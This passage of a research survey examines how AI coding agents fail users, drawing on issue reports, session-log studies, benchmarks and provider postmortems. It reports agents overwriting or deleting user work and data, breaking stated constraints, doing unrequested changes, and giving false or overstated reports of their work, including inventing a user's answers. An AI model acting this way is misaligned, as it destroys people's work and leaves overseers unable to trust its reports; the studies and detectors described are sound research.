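Of the 62 merged changes, 45 involve unexpected arguments, template conflicts or nonexistent names, which code can recognize. For example, code can easily check for a missing required path, and Gemini CLI's developers added such a check after a file-reading tool crashed. Ignored instructions and false statements account for 27 of the 39 cases that developers attributed to the model, and these are harder to detect because code can't easily check, for instance, whether an agent has respected a request to keep a change small.

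Some fixes make the harness accept a wider range of answers. In LangChain issue 11408, a component asked the model whether a document was relevant and expected YES or NO. The model replied "Not relevant (NO)", and the component failed. In *Make BooleanOutputParser more robust to non-binary responses*, dokatox changed the parser to accept such answers. The same reply counted as ignoring an instruction before the change and caused no failure afterward, although the model hadn't improved.

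Codex issue 10828 is harder to judge. The agent wrote that it was still working and would return when it had finished, but its turn had already ended and it did no more work. A user wanted Codex to notify users whenever a run stopped unexpectedly. A developer replied that OpenAI could do little except train the model better. The harness can't easily detect whether a stop is unexpected, since that depends on what the agent promised. But it can detect that the turn has ended, and if it had displayed a notice, the user would have known not to wait.

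### Codex issue 5807: overwritten work

In issue 5807, a user complained that Codex had overwritten their changes to a file without asking. The user suggested that the harness could record each file's version and stop before applying the model's edits if the file had since changed. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level."

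A version check would work however the model behaved, while training can only make a bad action less likely. But training could also cover cases where an agent destroys work without using the editing tool. OpenAI's list of dangerous operations includes "git reset --hard", which discards uncommitted changes to files under version control, and a check on edits wouldn't catch it. In *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create*, a user on OpenAI's forum reports that Codex similarly "cleaned up" by restoring files to their last saved version. Another user there recommends giving the agent its own copy of the project, which would avoid the conflict without changing the model or the editing tool.

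OpenAI noticed that its models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits, so it trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a simulated user who made conflicting changes. It rewarded the model for leaving those changes alone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) adds scores for later models and a harder test, in which an agent has to undo its own changes after a long run without touching the user's.

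| Model | Avoiding destructive actions | Preserving user work after long runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 |

The models got better at avoiding destructive actions over these releases, although the scores come from two reports and OpenAI may have changed the test in between. GPT-5.3-Codex had the best score on this test and the worst on the harder one. Even GPT-5.4 Thinking scored only 0.53 on the harder test, after training for that situation. The long runs were deliberately difficult, so failures should be less common in ordinary use, but the results still suggest a risk for someone who leaves an agent working overnight in a folder with unsaved changes.

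According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company combined training with instructions in Codex for the model to ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing. The harness supplies these instructions, so they are a repair outside the model, but they work only if the model follows them. Tibo describes a similar approach to a related problem. When the model couldn't apply an edit, it deleted and recreated the file, so an interruption between the two steps could leave the user without the file. The team planned to train future models not to do this and, in the meantime, to limit risky sequences of edits.

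A fix to one model may not carry over to the next. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. When GPT-5.6 deleted users' files, OpenAI called it an "honest mistake" by the model, but The Decoder reported that the company's immediate response was to steer users toward safer permission settings and add safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data.

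Issue 5807 therefore can't be attributed to the model or the harness alone. The model overwrote the file, and the harness let it do so without asking for confirmation. The developer may have been right that a version check wasn't enough, but training wasn't enough either, and OpenAI eventually changed both the model and the harness. A study that assigns each bug one root cause has to pick one of them.

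## Failures that developers correct during coding sessions

Filing a bug report takes much longer than telling an agent "I said not to touch the tests," so most complaints of this kind probably never reach an issue tracker. They do appear in session logs, which record the developer's messages, the agent's replies and often its tool calls.

Few of these logs are public. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Microsoft, uses a sample of 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026 to study the demands that coding agents place on computing systems. Researchers without such access rely on developers who publish their logs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from public projects whose developers use Entire, a tool that saves each session alongside the code it produced. The collection had 6,000 sessions at its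 first release in April 2026 and almost 18,000 by September.

The largest study of failures in such logs, which Vaughan summarized, is *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It combined 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat with 14,789 that developers had exported using another tool, SpecStory. The 20,574 sessions come from 1,639 repositories and run from September 2024 to April 2026. About 59% took place in code editors such as Cursor, and the rest in command-line tools, mainly Claude Code.

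Tang and colleagues looked for "developer-agent misalignment", which they define as any breakdown that becomes visible because the developer corrects the agent or objects. In alignment research, "misalignment" alone usually means that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. An ignored instruction isn't evidence of such aims, because the agent may have lost the instruction in a long conversation, misunderstood it or made a mistake, and chat logs rarely show which of these happened.

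### How a language model found 16,118 episodes

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each session whole, because a complaint in the eighth message may make sense only alongside an instruction in the third. For each breakdown, it wrote a short description and quoted the supporting messages. This produced 29,896 candidate episodes.

Many of the failures that GPT-5.4 first recorded were wrong. The prompt told it to record only failures that the developer had visibly objected to, but it also included agent behavior that only GPT-5.4 had judged to be a failure. In other cases it recorded that an agent hadn't done something when the log might just not show the tool call. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.4 check every candidate against its quotations, and this second pass kept 16,118, or 54%. More than 5,000 of the rejected episodes contained no objection from the developer. GPT-5.4 had thus failed to follow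 a clear instruction thousands of times, which is not a good reason to infer that it had a secret agenda.

Two people then reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine (95% confidence interval 89% to 96%). At that rate, about 1,100 of the 16,118 episodes are false alarms. They also rated the process's coverage of 30 sessions from 0 to 2, where 2 meant that it had caught every valid episode. The average was 1.77.

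GPT-5.4 also labeled each episode's symptom, cause, damage and resolution. The researchers labeled 100 episodes themselves to check its accuracy. GPT-5.4 matched their labels exactly for 84% of symptoms, 72% of causes and 64% of severity ratings. The two human annotators had agreed on 65% of causes and 71% of severity ratings before discussing their differences, so cause and severity are hard for people to judge too.

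### What the agents did wrong

| Symptom | All episodes | In editors | On the command line | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% | Turning a small database change into a full migration, against instructions |
| Misread intent | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% | Adding endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% | Confirming that a feature works when its database column is missing |
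| Faulty implementation | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% | Writing a test that expects the wrong year |
| Wrong diagnosis | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% | Blaming outdated settings for errors in the project's own files |
| Overreach | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% | Changing a slide's format when asked why it looked that way |
| Malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% | Joining commands with a symbol that PowerShell rejects |

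The percentages add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels, and about 30% have two or more. If a developer tells an agent to run the tests before finishing, and it skips them but reports that they passed, the episode counts as both a constraint violation and inaccurate self-reporting. Of the inaccurate reports, 28% also involve a violated constraint. Constraint violations occur in 38% of episodes but account for 29% of all labels. The 29% is the fairer figure to compare with a study that gives each failure a single label.

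A constraint violation occurs when an agent breaks a limit that the user stated explicitly. Most are mundane. For example, agents kept asking for confirmation after developers told them to stop, started a new to-do list instead of using the existing one, or marked tasks as done without waiting for approval.

Misread intent covers ambiguous requests. The developer in the scrolling example had only asked, "could we paginate?" The agent could have prevented the mistake by asking what the developer meant, but Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

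Tang and colleagues found 13 episodes per 100 user messages in editors and 5 on the command line. Multiplying these rates by the shares in the table gives roughly 4 constraint violations per 100 messages in editors and 2.5 on the command line. Constraint violations make up a larger share of episodes on the command line, but they don't seem to happen more often per message. The agents and tasks also differ between the two settings, so the comparison needs some care.

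The failure rate depends heavily on what researchers count. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users pushed back after 46% of prompts. That is many times the rate that Tang and colleagues report for the command line, although the two collections overlap. Baumann and colleagues count any correction, including one that supplies information the agent didn't have. Tang and colleagues count only breakdowns that materially held up the work, and they could treat several complaints about the same problem as one episode.

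### Why the causes remain uncertain

| Cause | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Failure to follow a clear instruction | 36.5% |
| Impossible to determine | 26.9% |
| Ambiguous or incomplete instruction | 15.4% |
| Acting before checking the project | 11.1% |
| Doing more than the developer asked | 9.5% |
| Losing earlier context | 4.3% |
| Letting a default habit override an instruction | 2.4% |

Failure to follow instructions is the largest class, accounting for 74% of the causes of constraint violations. Tang and colleagues use it for cases where an agent had a clear instruction, didn't follow it, and nothing in the log, such as ambiguity or lost context, explains why. The label therefore mostly restates the violation rather than explaining it.

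The logs also show little about the harness. The study covers the weeks in spring 2026 when the Claude Code bug was deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and in a log the resulting forgetfulness would look like a fault in the model. If the harness had dropped an instruction while compacting the conversation, the log would still contain the instruction, and the agent would appear to have ignored it.

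Problems with the developer's request caused only 15.4% of the episodes. This may be an underestimate, because GPT-5.4 judged the requests from the log alone, while the developers knew what they had left out.

### Eleven episodes with lasting damage

In 90.5% of the episodes, the only harm was that the developer wasted effort or lost trust. Another 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Eleven episodes, or 0.07%, did damage that was hard to reverse. In most of the remaining 1%, the log didn't show the outcome.

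Of those 11 episodes, five affected systems outside the project, four affected the project's other files or its version history, one affected the code the agent was working on, and one affected the software environment. One agent finalized a release without waiting for confirmation. Another rewrote a project's version history and deleted uncommitted work, and a third downgraded essential packages in an environment for training models.

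The case Tang and colleagues describe most fully began when a developer asked a coding agent for help with passwordless login. The application kept its user accounts in Amazon Cognito, which the developer managed through Terraform, a tool that creates and changes cloud systems from configuration files. Some settings can't be changed on an existing Cognito account store, so when they are edited, Terraform may delete the store and create a new one. The agent's edits caused such a replacement, which the developer said destroyed existing user data. The agent then proposed changes that would have deleted the store again. The developer went back to the old code, recovered what they could by hand and told the agent only to plan.

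GPT-5.4 labeled this a constraint violation, although according to its own description, the agent should have inferred the constraint once the data loss was visible. The quoted messages don't show that the developer had previously ruled out replacing the account store. The most harmful example in the paper might therefore fit better under wrong diagnosis or careless execution than under disobedience.

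The severity figures are also the study's least reliable. GPT-5.4's severity ratings differed from the researchers' on 36 of the 100 test episodes. If GPT-5.4 rated about 90 of the 100 as causing only lost effort or trust, as it did in the full collection, the researchers must have rated at least 26 of those 90 differently. They may have rated some of the 26 as milder, but the 8.4% figure for reversible damage looks low. By the written definition, wrong code counts as damage once the agent has applied it to the project, yet GPT-5.4 found damage in only a quarter of the faulty implementations.

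Tang and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to repeat the whole process on 500 sessions. The two models often disagreed about whether an episode had only wasted effort or had also done reversible damage. Both classified fewer than 2% of episodes as causing damage that was hard to reverse. This supports the general finding that such damage is rare, but 2% of the 16,118 episodes would be about 320 instead of 11.

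Eleven episodes of lasting damage in 20,574 sessions is about one in every 1,900. At the same rate, about 7,000 of the 13 million Copilot sessions in the June 2026 sample would have ended in lasting damage. Nobody has checked whether the rate applies there, and the users, tools and models differ between the two samples.

Developers did much to keep the damage small. Only 9% of the episodes show a resolution within the session. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself. These proportions partly follow from the study's design, because a mistake that the agent fixes before anyone complains doesn't produce an episode.

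### Fewer failures, in different proportions

The number of episodes per 100 user messages fell by about 12 between February 2025 and April 2026, according to the trend line that Tang and colleagues fitted to the data. Over the same period, constraint violations and inaccurate self-reporting became a larger share of the episodes, while wrong diagnosis, overreach and faulty implementation became a smaller share.

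A type of failure can make up a larger share of corrections even as it becomes less frequent. Suppose developers once corrected agents 20 times per 100 messages, and 6 of those corrections concerned constraints. If they later made 8 corrections per 100 messages, 3 of them about constraints, the share would have risen from 30% to 38% while the number of constraint violations halved. The published trends are compatible with this pattern, so they don't show that agents broke rules or misreported their work more often than before.

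The evidence is stronger for the increase in constraint violations than for the increase in inaccurate self-reporting. Command-line sessions became more common during the study, and both symptoms make up a larger share there. When the researchers analyzed editors and the command line separately, constraint violations still rose significantly in each. The increase in inaccurate self-reporting was no longer statistically significant in either, so much of it may come from the move to the command line.

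Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code and finished tasks, which are easy to measure, more than following a particular developer's rules or being honest about what is unfinished. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

In SWE-chat's April release, 44% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the version that developers saved to the project. By September, the figure had risen to 59%. Developers decided not to keep much of the rest. Better agents may not fully explain the increase, because the collection also grew from 205 to 707 repositories over that period, and the share of sessions from Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%.

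### Failures that nobody objected to

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, call a failure invisible if the user doesn't notice it or doesn't react. The user may even thank the AI system for a wrong answer. A count of corrections misses these failures, as well as those that developers notice but fix without comment.

This affects the ranking of symptoms. A developer can fix a small coding mistake by changing one line, especially in an editor. An agent that keeps ignoring a rule is harder to correct quickly, so the developer is more likely to complain. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they observed constraint violations and overreach more completely than small coding errors. The true gap between constraint violations (38.3%) and faulty implementation (17.8%) is therefore probably smaller, and the order could even be reversed.

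Security flaws can go unnoticed. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known risky patterns, on each project before and after every saved change. Changes introduced 0.47 findings per 1,000 lines when an agent had written nearly all of the code, and 0.12 when a person had written all of it. A finding isn't necessarily a flaw that an attacker could use, but few developers would spot one by reading the agent's summary.

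SWE-chat also omits sessions whose output the developer abandoned, because Entire publishes a log only when the developer saves code from the session. The omitted sessions may well include ones in which an agent ruined the work. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average score of 73 out of 100 for success. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would be 59 if abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each scored zero.

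The developers are also an unusual group. They chose to publish their conversations with an agent, and about 16% of the SWE-chat sessions come from Entire's own code repository. No sessions come from companies' private projects.

### False claims in work reports

Coding agents usually write a short report when they finish a task, and a developer who delegates a lot of work may read little else. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied reports that contain false or unsupported claims about the agent's own work.

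They began with 1,221 episodes that Tang and colleagues had labeled as inaccurate self-reporting, and kept those in which a developer challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 such claims.

| Problem | Share of 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", though the changes had gone to the wrong repository |
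| Misreported observation | 13.3% | A count of 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | A guess about silent audio, presented as the established cause |
| Evidence from the wrong source or version | 8.3% | A new version declared healthy on the basis of a check of the old one |

Most of these agents had done real work. In the first example, the agent had merged the changes, passed 225 tests and uploaded the result, but to a place where the developer's pull request (a proposal to merge code) couldn't pick it up. Only 13 of the 339 claims misreported whether or when the agent had taken an action, or what that action had changed. Wholly invented checks, like the browser inspection in Codex issue 6562, therefore seem to be a small part of the problem, and false reports typically overstate a true result.

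Correcting a false claim took a median of three further messages from the developer and nearly six minutes of recorded activity. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer.

Yang and colleagues took one report from each of a random sample of SWE-chat sessions and compared every claim with the record of what the agent had done. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. They also tested a detector on most of these reports, and its accuracy figures imply that roughly one claim in five was unfaithful.

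Tang and colleagues found about 3,600 episodes of inaccurate self-reporting, in at most 18% of their sessions. Yang and colleagues used a different sample and standard, but the gap between the two studies suggests that developers let many unfaithful claims pass. Some of these claims will have been harmless. Yang and colleagues also count a claim as unfaithful if it goes beyond what the record establishes, even if it is true.

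*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research lab Transluce (2026), applied a much stricter standard and found a much lower rate, with agents severely overselling their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. A claim counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as hiding that code already in use was untested. Transluce used Claude Opus 5 to judge 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and its own work, and had a second model argue against each serious finding.

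In one flagrant case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a design, but its broken question tool returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented the user's choices, saved them as "Implementation Decisions" and presented a summary. The user asked where the answers had come from. Most people would call this fabrication, though we can't tell from the log whether the agent was trying to deceive anyone. Transluce didn't count honest misreadings of real evidence as severe cases, but it did count invented evidence, whether or not it was clear from the log that the agent knew better. The judges couldn't see the full code, so they sometimes couldn't tell how much a false claim mattered.

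Software can catch many of these claims. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into separate claims and compare each with the agent's earlier messages and tool results. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. In one report, an agent described a list as having "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged this error, which the simpler method missed. The detector's designers also annotated the test reports, so it might do less well by someone else's standards.

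### Unrequested changes in controlled tests

A controlled test does not depend on complaints, because researchers can inspect everything the agent changed. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built about 7,400 small tasks from 115 real repositories. In each task, an agent has to write a function, move or delete a file, or run or test existing code. The researchers check for 11 kinds of misbehavior. They detect seven by comparing files before and after the task, and use a language model to judge the other four from the agent's log.

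Agents often made unrequested changes. In the file-management tasks, they deleted files they should have kept in up to 24% of cases, depending on the agent and model. When one agent needed only to run or test code, it made unnecessary changes to the software environment, such as installing packages, in 53% of cases.

Some of the highest failure rates are for minor faults. In the code-writing tasks, OpenHands with GPT-5 was recorded as altering the body of the original function in 59% of cases, but for these tasks the measure covers only the docstring, the text that explains what a function does. Agents failed a test of reading the right files in up to 98.5% of cases, but opening one unnecessary file counted as a failure, as did missing a necessary one.

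The tests also show how much the harness matters. Three agents in the study ran on the same model, GPT-5, and a fourth, Claude Code, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Result in code-writing tasks | smolagents (GPT-5) | OpenHands (GPT-5) | Agno (GPT-5) | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with invalid syntax | 6.7% | 0.2% | 31.8% | 0.0% |
| Altered docstring | 50.5% | 59.3% | 31.0% | 2.2% |
| Task not completed as instructed | 9.5% | 18.0% | 70.8% | 1.0% |

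GPT-5 almost always wrote valid code with OpenHands, but it failed often enough with Agno that a developer who used only Agno might think the model couldn't. The last row is less certain than the others because the judging model's assessments of whether an agent had followed its instructions matched people's in only 72% of cases. All these models date from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better.

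In these tests, the agents mostly went beyond the task without breaking an explicit rule, which is closer to overreach than to constraint violation. Overreach appears in only 10.2% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues collected, but developers may not notice an extra file or a reworded docstring, or may not care enough to object.

Do and colleagues then tried to reduce the misbehavior, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model. With smolagents, the rate averaged 12.8% across the 11 measures before any changes. Adding written rules to the prompt, such as an instruction to inspect the relevant files first, barely changed the rate (13.0%). Giving the agent narrower tools, including one that can change only a single function, lowered it to 10.5%. The rate fell to 6.1% when another model selected the rules and tools that suited each task. In OpenHands, the rate fell only from 18.2% to 12.3% at best,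 partly because the agent could still bypass the new tools by using its ordinary file editor and the command line.

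## Service incidents and security flaws recorded outside issue trackers

Most agents send their prompts to a model on a provider's computers. If those computers fail, a customer such as the online shop sees only an error, a delay or a strange answer, and can't investigate the cause. Providers record these incidents in internal databases and occasionally publish an account of one. Security researchers keep separate records of vulnerabilities.

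### Incidents at Microsoft

For *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used Microsoft's incident database, which contains engineers' discussions, root causes and repair steps. They collected hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in AI services such as Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. For comparison, they took an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services. To study causes, they read a much smaller set of high-severity AI incidents whose root causes were recorded in detail. Company policy kept them from publishing exact numbers, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

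| Root cause | Share of high-severity AI incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | A faulty graphics chip produces gibberish |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Engineers set up too few copies of a model during maintenance |
| Code | 21.5% | An upload function accepts a badly formatted training file |
| Customer's use of the service | 14.1% | A customer's inefficient queries overload the processors |
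| Operator error | 12.7% | Someone uses expired credentials |

None of these classes covers the model's own mistakes. But in 14.5% of the incidents, the main symptom was a bad result returned without an error. Poor answers made up 10.7% of all incidents, and mistakes by the filters that block harmful content made up 3.8%. Chen, Yan and colleagues list faulty hardware, wrong settings, code defects and misuse as possible causes of unexpected output. An ordinary invented answer affects one conversation and gives an on-call engineer nothing to repair, so it would seldom become a high-severity incident.

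People, such as customers and engineers, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in other services. Automated monitors found the rest. One monitor in the study raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour, but it would count a fluent wrong answer as a success. Wrong answers don't explain the whole difference, because 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. The AI monitors also raised more false alarms (11.0%, against 3.8% elsewhere).

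AI incidents took 72% longer to bring under control than other incidents, averaging 1.12 time units compared with 0.65. (Microsoft didn't disclose the unit.) Incidents that people report generally take longer than those that monitors detect. But AI incidents took longer within each group too, so the difference in detection can't be the only reason.

How engineers ended an incident often had little to do with its cause. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the AI incidents, but a code change ended only 7.6%. Engineers preferred faster measures, such as returning to an earlier version (15.2%), and 19.7% of the incidents ended without intervention. A permanent repair may follow, so inferring causes from these first repairs would greatly undercount code bugs.

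In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) classified a smaller and more recent set of Microsoft incidents, 156 high-severity failures from April to June 2025 in a service that runs models for customers. They attributed 94 (60%) to the inference engine, the software that loads a model and uses it to generate tokens. Another 31 (20%) came from infrastructure, 25 (16%) from model configuration and 6 (4%) from operations, such as badly set alerts.

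The 60% attributed to engine failures mixes causes with symptoms. Timeouts make up about 40% of these failures, and crashes and delays another 18%, but these terms describe what went wrong, not why. If an incident had several contributing factors, the researchers classified it by the one its summary mentioned first. Another team could reasonably reclassify some of the 94 engine failures as infrastructure or configuration problems.

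Some of the timeouts were integration failures. On long-running requests, the customer-facing part of the service timed out and returned an error, while the part running the model went on to finish the answer. Engineers fixed this partly by streaming the answer as the model generated it, which kept the connection open. One customer's timeout rate fell from 2.72% to 0.47% between February and March 2025.

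Monitors caught 74% of the 156 incidents before a customer reported them, compared with 62% in the earlier study. The two studies cover different services and levels of severity, so the higher rate may not mean that monitoring improved. Most of the 156 incidents were also easy for monitors to detect, since 74% produced a general server error and only about five involved invalid output.

In 75 cases (48%), engineers took no action or watched until the problem passed. They wrote an urgent fix in 44 cases (28%) and added computing capacity in 15. A quarter of the incidents lasted more than about 32 hours in April and 49 hours in May. Ranganathan and colleagues did not compare these results with other cloud services.

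### Bugs in inference engines

Public bug reports show more of what goes wrong inside an engine. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sampled closed reports about five open-source engines (llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM) and confirmed 929 bugs. About 65% caused a crash, 13% produced unexpected output, and 11% made a feature fail while the engine kept running.

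In 102 of the bugs, or 11%, the engine spoiled the text that the model generated.

| What was wrong with the text | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Garbled characters | 37 |
| No coherent meaning | 20 |
| Different results on different setups, with randomness turned off | 17 |
| Far too short, or endless | 15 |
| The same string over and over | 13 |

In one vLLM bug, a mistake in the code that represents token order made the engine produce different text from the original model. A TensorRT-LLM user got wrong tokens because the model's file and the engine stored numbers at different precisions. In a DeepSpeed bug, the output kept repeating the letter "e".

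Liu, Zhang and colleagues label only 1% of the bugs as silent errors, but they reserve the term for hidden faults, such as converting a damaged model file without a warning. Counting every wrong result without an error message would raise the figure to as much as 14%.

Mistakes in the engines' functions, such as faulty algorithms and misused APIs, account for 41% of the causes. Incompatible hardware or software accounts for 29%, and configuration for 23%. The researchers discarded reports that didn't concern a defect in the engine, so the study doesn't show how often strange answers come from the model instead. Someone who runs an open model can check whether the engine is at fault by running the same model on another engine, but a customer of a closed model such as Claude can't.

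### How server faults made Claude seem worse

In August 2025, developers complained widely that Claude's answers had become worse. The decline was real, and Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes it entirely to three infrastructure faults. According to The Decoder, some developers had speculated that Anthropic was holding back quality or had quietly changed its models.

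| Fault | Introduced | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer prompts | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Poorer answers, often throughout a conversation |
| Wrong setting for token generation on Google's TPU chips | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code |
| New code set off a bug in the compiler, which translates programs for the chips | August 25–26 | Haiku 3.5, probably some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The same prompt could work once and fail the next time |

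The first fault initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. On Amazon's cloud service, the share peaked at 0.18%.

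The third fault looked most like a model error. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a probability, and separate code keeps the most likely tokens and picks one. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely tokens. Under certain conditions, the compiler bug made this method return completely wrong tokens, and the most probable token could be left out.

Suppose the shop's assistant is about to state the return period for the headphones, in days, and the model assigns a probability of 90% to "thirty" and 6% to "sixty". If the code drops "thirty", the assistant will probably write "sixty". The shop would see a fluent sentence with the wrong number and conclude that the model had misread the policy.

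Anthropic's engineers had unknowingly hidden this bug in December 2024, when they added a workaround for a related problem. They removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug was still hard to reproduce because it could appear or disappear depending on whether their debugging tools were on. They eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

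Providers notice outages much sooner. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) records an outage on June 16, 2026, in which about 10% of requests to several models failed. The company posted a notice within six minutes, and the outage lasted about two hours. Anthropic took a month to begin fixing the routing fault, which at its worst affected a larger share of requests to one model.

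Anthropic's benchmarks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. User complaints were inconsistent because each fault caused different symptoms on a different set of machines. Detailed accounts from users helped Anthropic isolate the faults, according to its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025).

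InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who criticized the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. Such tests might have caught the compiler bug, but they could easily have missed it because it appeared only with certain models and certain numbers of simultaneous requests. They would not have caught the routing fault, because the code that generated the answers was working correctly.

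Three changes to Anthropic's products, not its servers, caused the decline in the spring of 2026. The bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests and tests of the whole system. Two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. The three changes also reached different users at different times, so they looked like a general, uneven decline in the model. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code change with access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't.

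Anthropic made another of the three changes, the instruction to keep answers short, partly to correct for Opus 4.7 being wordier than its predecessor.

Problems on Anthropic's servers may have caused some of the 159 Claude Code bugs that Zhang, Dai and colleagues attributed to the model. The postmortems can't show how many, because a company has little reason to publish one when an investigation finds only the model's usual mistakes.

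### Twenty-two silent failures in one assistant

An agent's harness can also turn a small technical fault into a convincing false statement. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) analyzes 22 incidents from April to June 2026 in a personal assistant that Wu built and runs on a single Mac. The assistant carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, uses eight model providers and sends its results through messaging apps. Wu included only incidents in which every automated indicator had looked healthy for a time while something was wrong.

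| How the failure escaped notice | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Someone skipped an operational step, or a diagnostic tool didn't work | 8 |
| The software lost an error message or removed the useful part | 5 |
| The code relied on a wrong assumption about its input or surroundings | 4 |
| The system presented an error or misleading context as plausible, false text | 4 |
| The operating system behaved unexpectedly | 1 |

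Wu divides the cause of each incident into three parts. The trigger is the event that starts the failure, the amplifier is the design flaw that lets it spread, and the concealer is whatever keeps people from noticing it, such as a missing check or a status file that always reads "ok".

In one incident, the assistant sent Wu a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. The analysis came from a nightly job that uses a model to pick out interesting signals from about 290 notes, then uses a model to combine them. A malformed character in text collected from the web triggered the incident. It interrupted the code that was writing a request, so only part of the request went out, and the receiving program rejected it with an error.

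The job's logging code then printed the error message to standard output, where programs write their results. A script read that output and saved it as if it were signals from the notes. This made the failure worse, because the error became input for the next step. The model received lines such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" with an instruction to look for common themes, and it wrote about trouble at a technology platform.

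The failure presumably went unnoticed because nothing checked whether the saved text contained real signals. The model's fluent writing made it harder to spot, since Wu would have noticed an empty summary at once.

Removing malformed characters would have fixed the trigger, but any other rejected request could have produced another invented story. Wu also added a single operator to the logging code to send its messages to the separate channel for errors, which broke the chain of events that led to the invented story. According to Wu, every failure that recurred had been given a repair that addressed only the trigger.

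A user who saw only the finished article would call it a hallucination. Wu argues that in all four incidents with false text, the model behaved as trained and the system was at fault for giving it bad context. That fairly describes the platform crisis, although a more careful model might have reported that its input contained only error messages.

The argument fits two of the other incidents less well. In one, the model had an accurate list of research papers but announced a software release that hadn't happened, which is closer to a model-behavior failure. In the other, the call to the model failed and an ordinary script sent out leftover headings as a weekly review, so no model wrote the text.

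Another incident is a clear integration failure. The agent wrote "task complete" in HEARTBEAT.md, which it was using as a notepad but which the underlying software reserved for a special purpose. When the file contained text, the software instructed the model to reply with a short code if nothing needed attention, and another component removed that code from outgoing messages. As a result, every message to the assistant got an empty reply for 13 hours, though each component was working as designed.

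The longest failure lasted 60 days. Backups to an external disk kept failing because macOS denied the backup job access. macOS also blocked the tools Wu was using to investigate, and the system recorded their empty results as normal.

A person reading the assistant's output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. The system's 4,286 unit tests caught almost none, as expected, because a bug they caught would not have become a silent incident. Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the system's existing audit checks couldn't have fully caught any of them in advance. Checks added afterward would at least partly block 13 of them from recurring.

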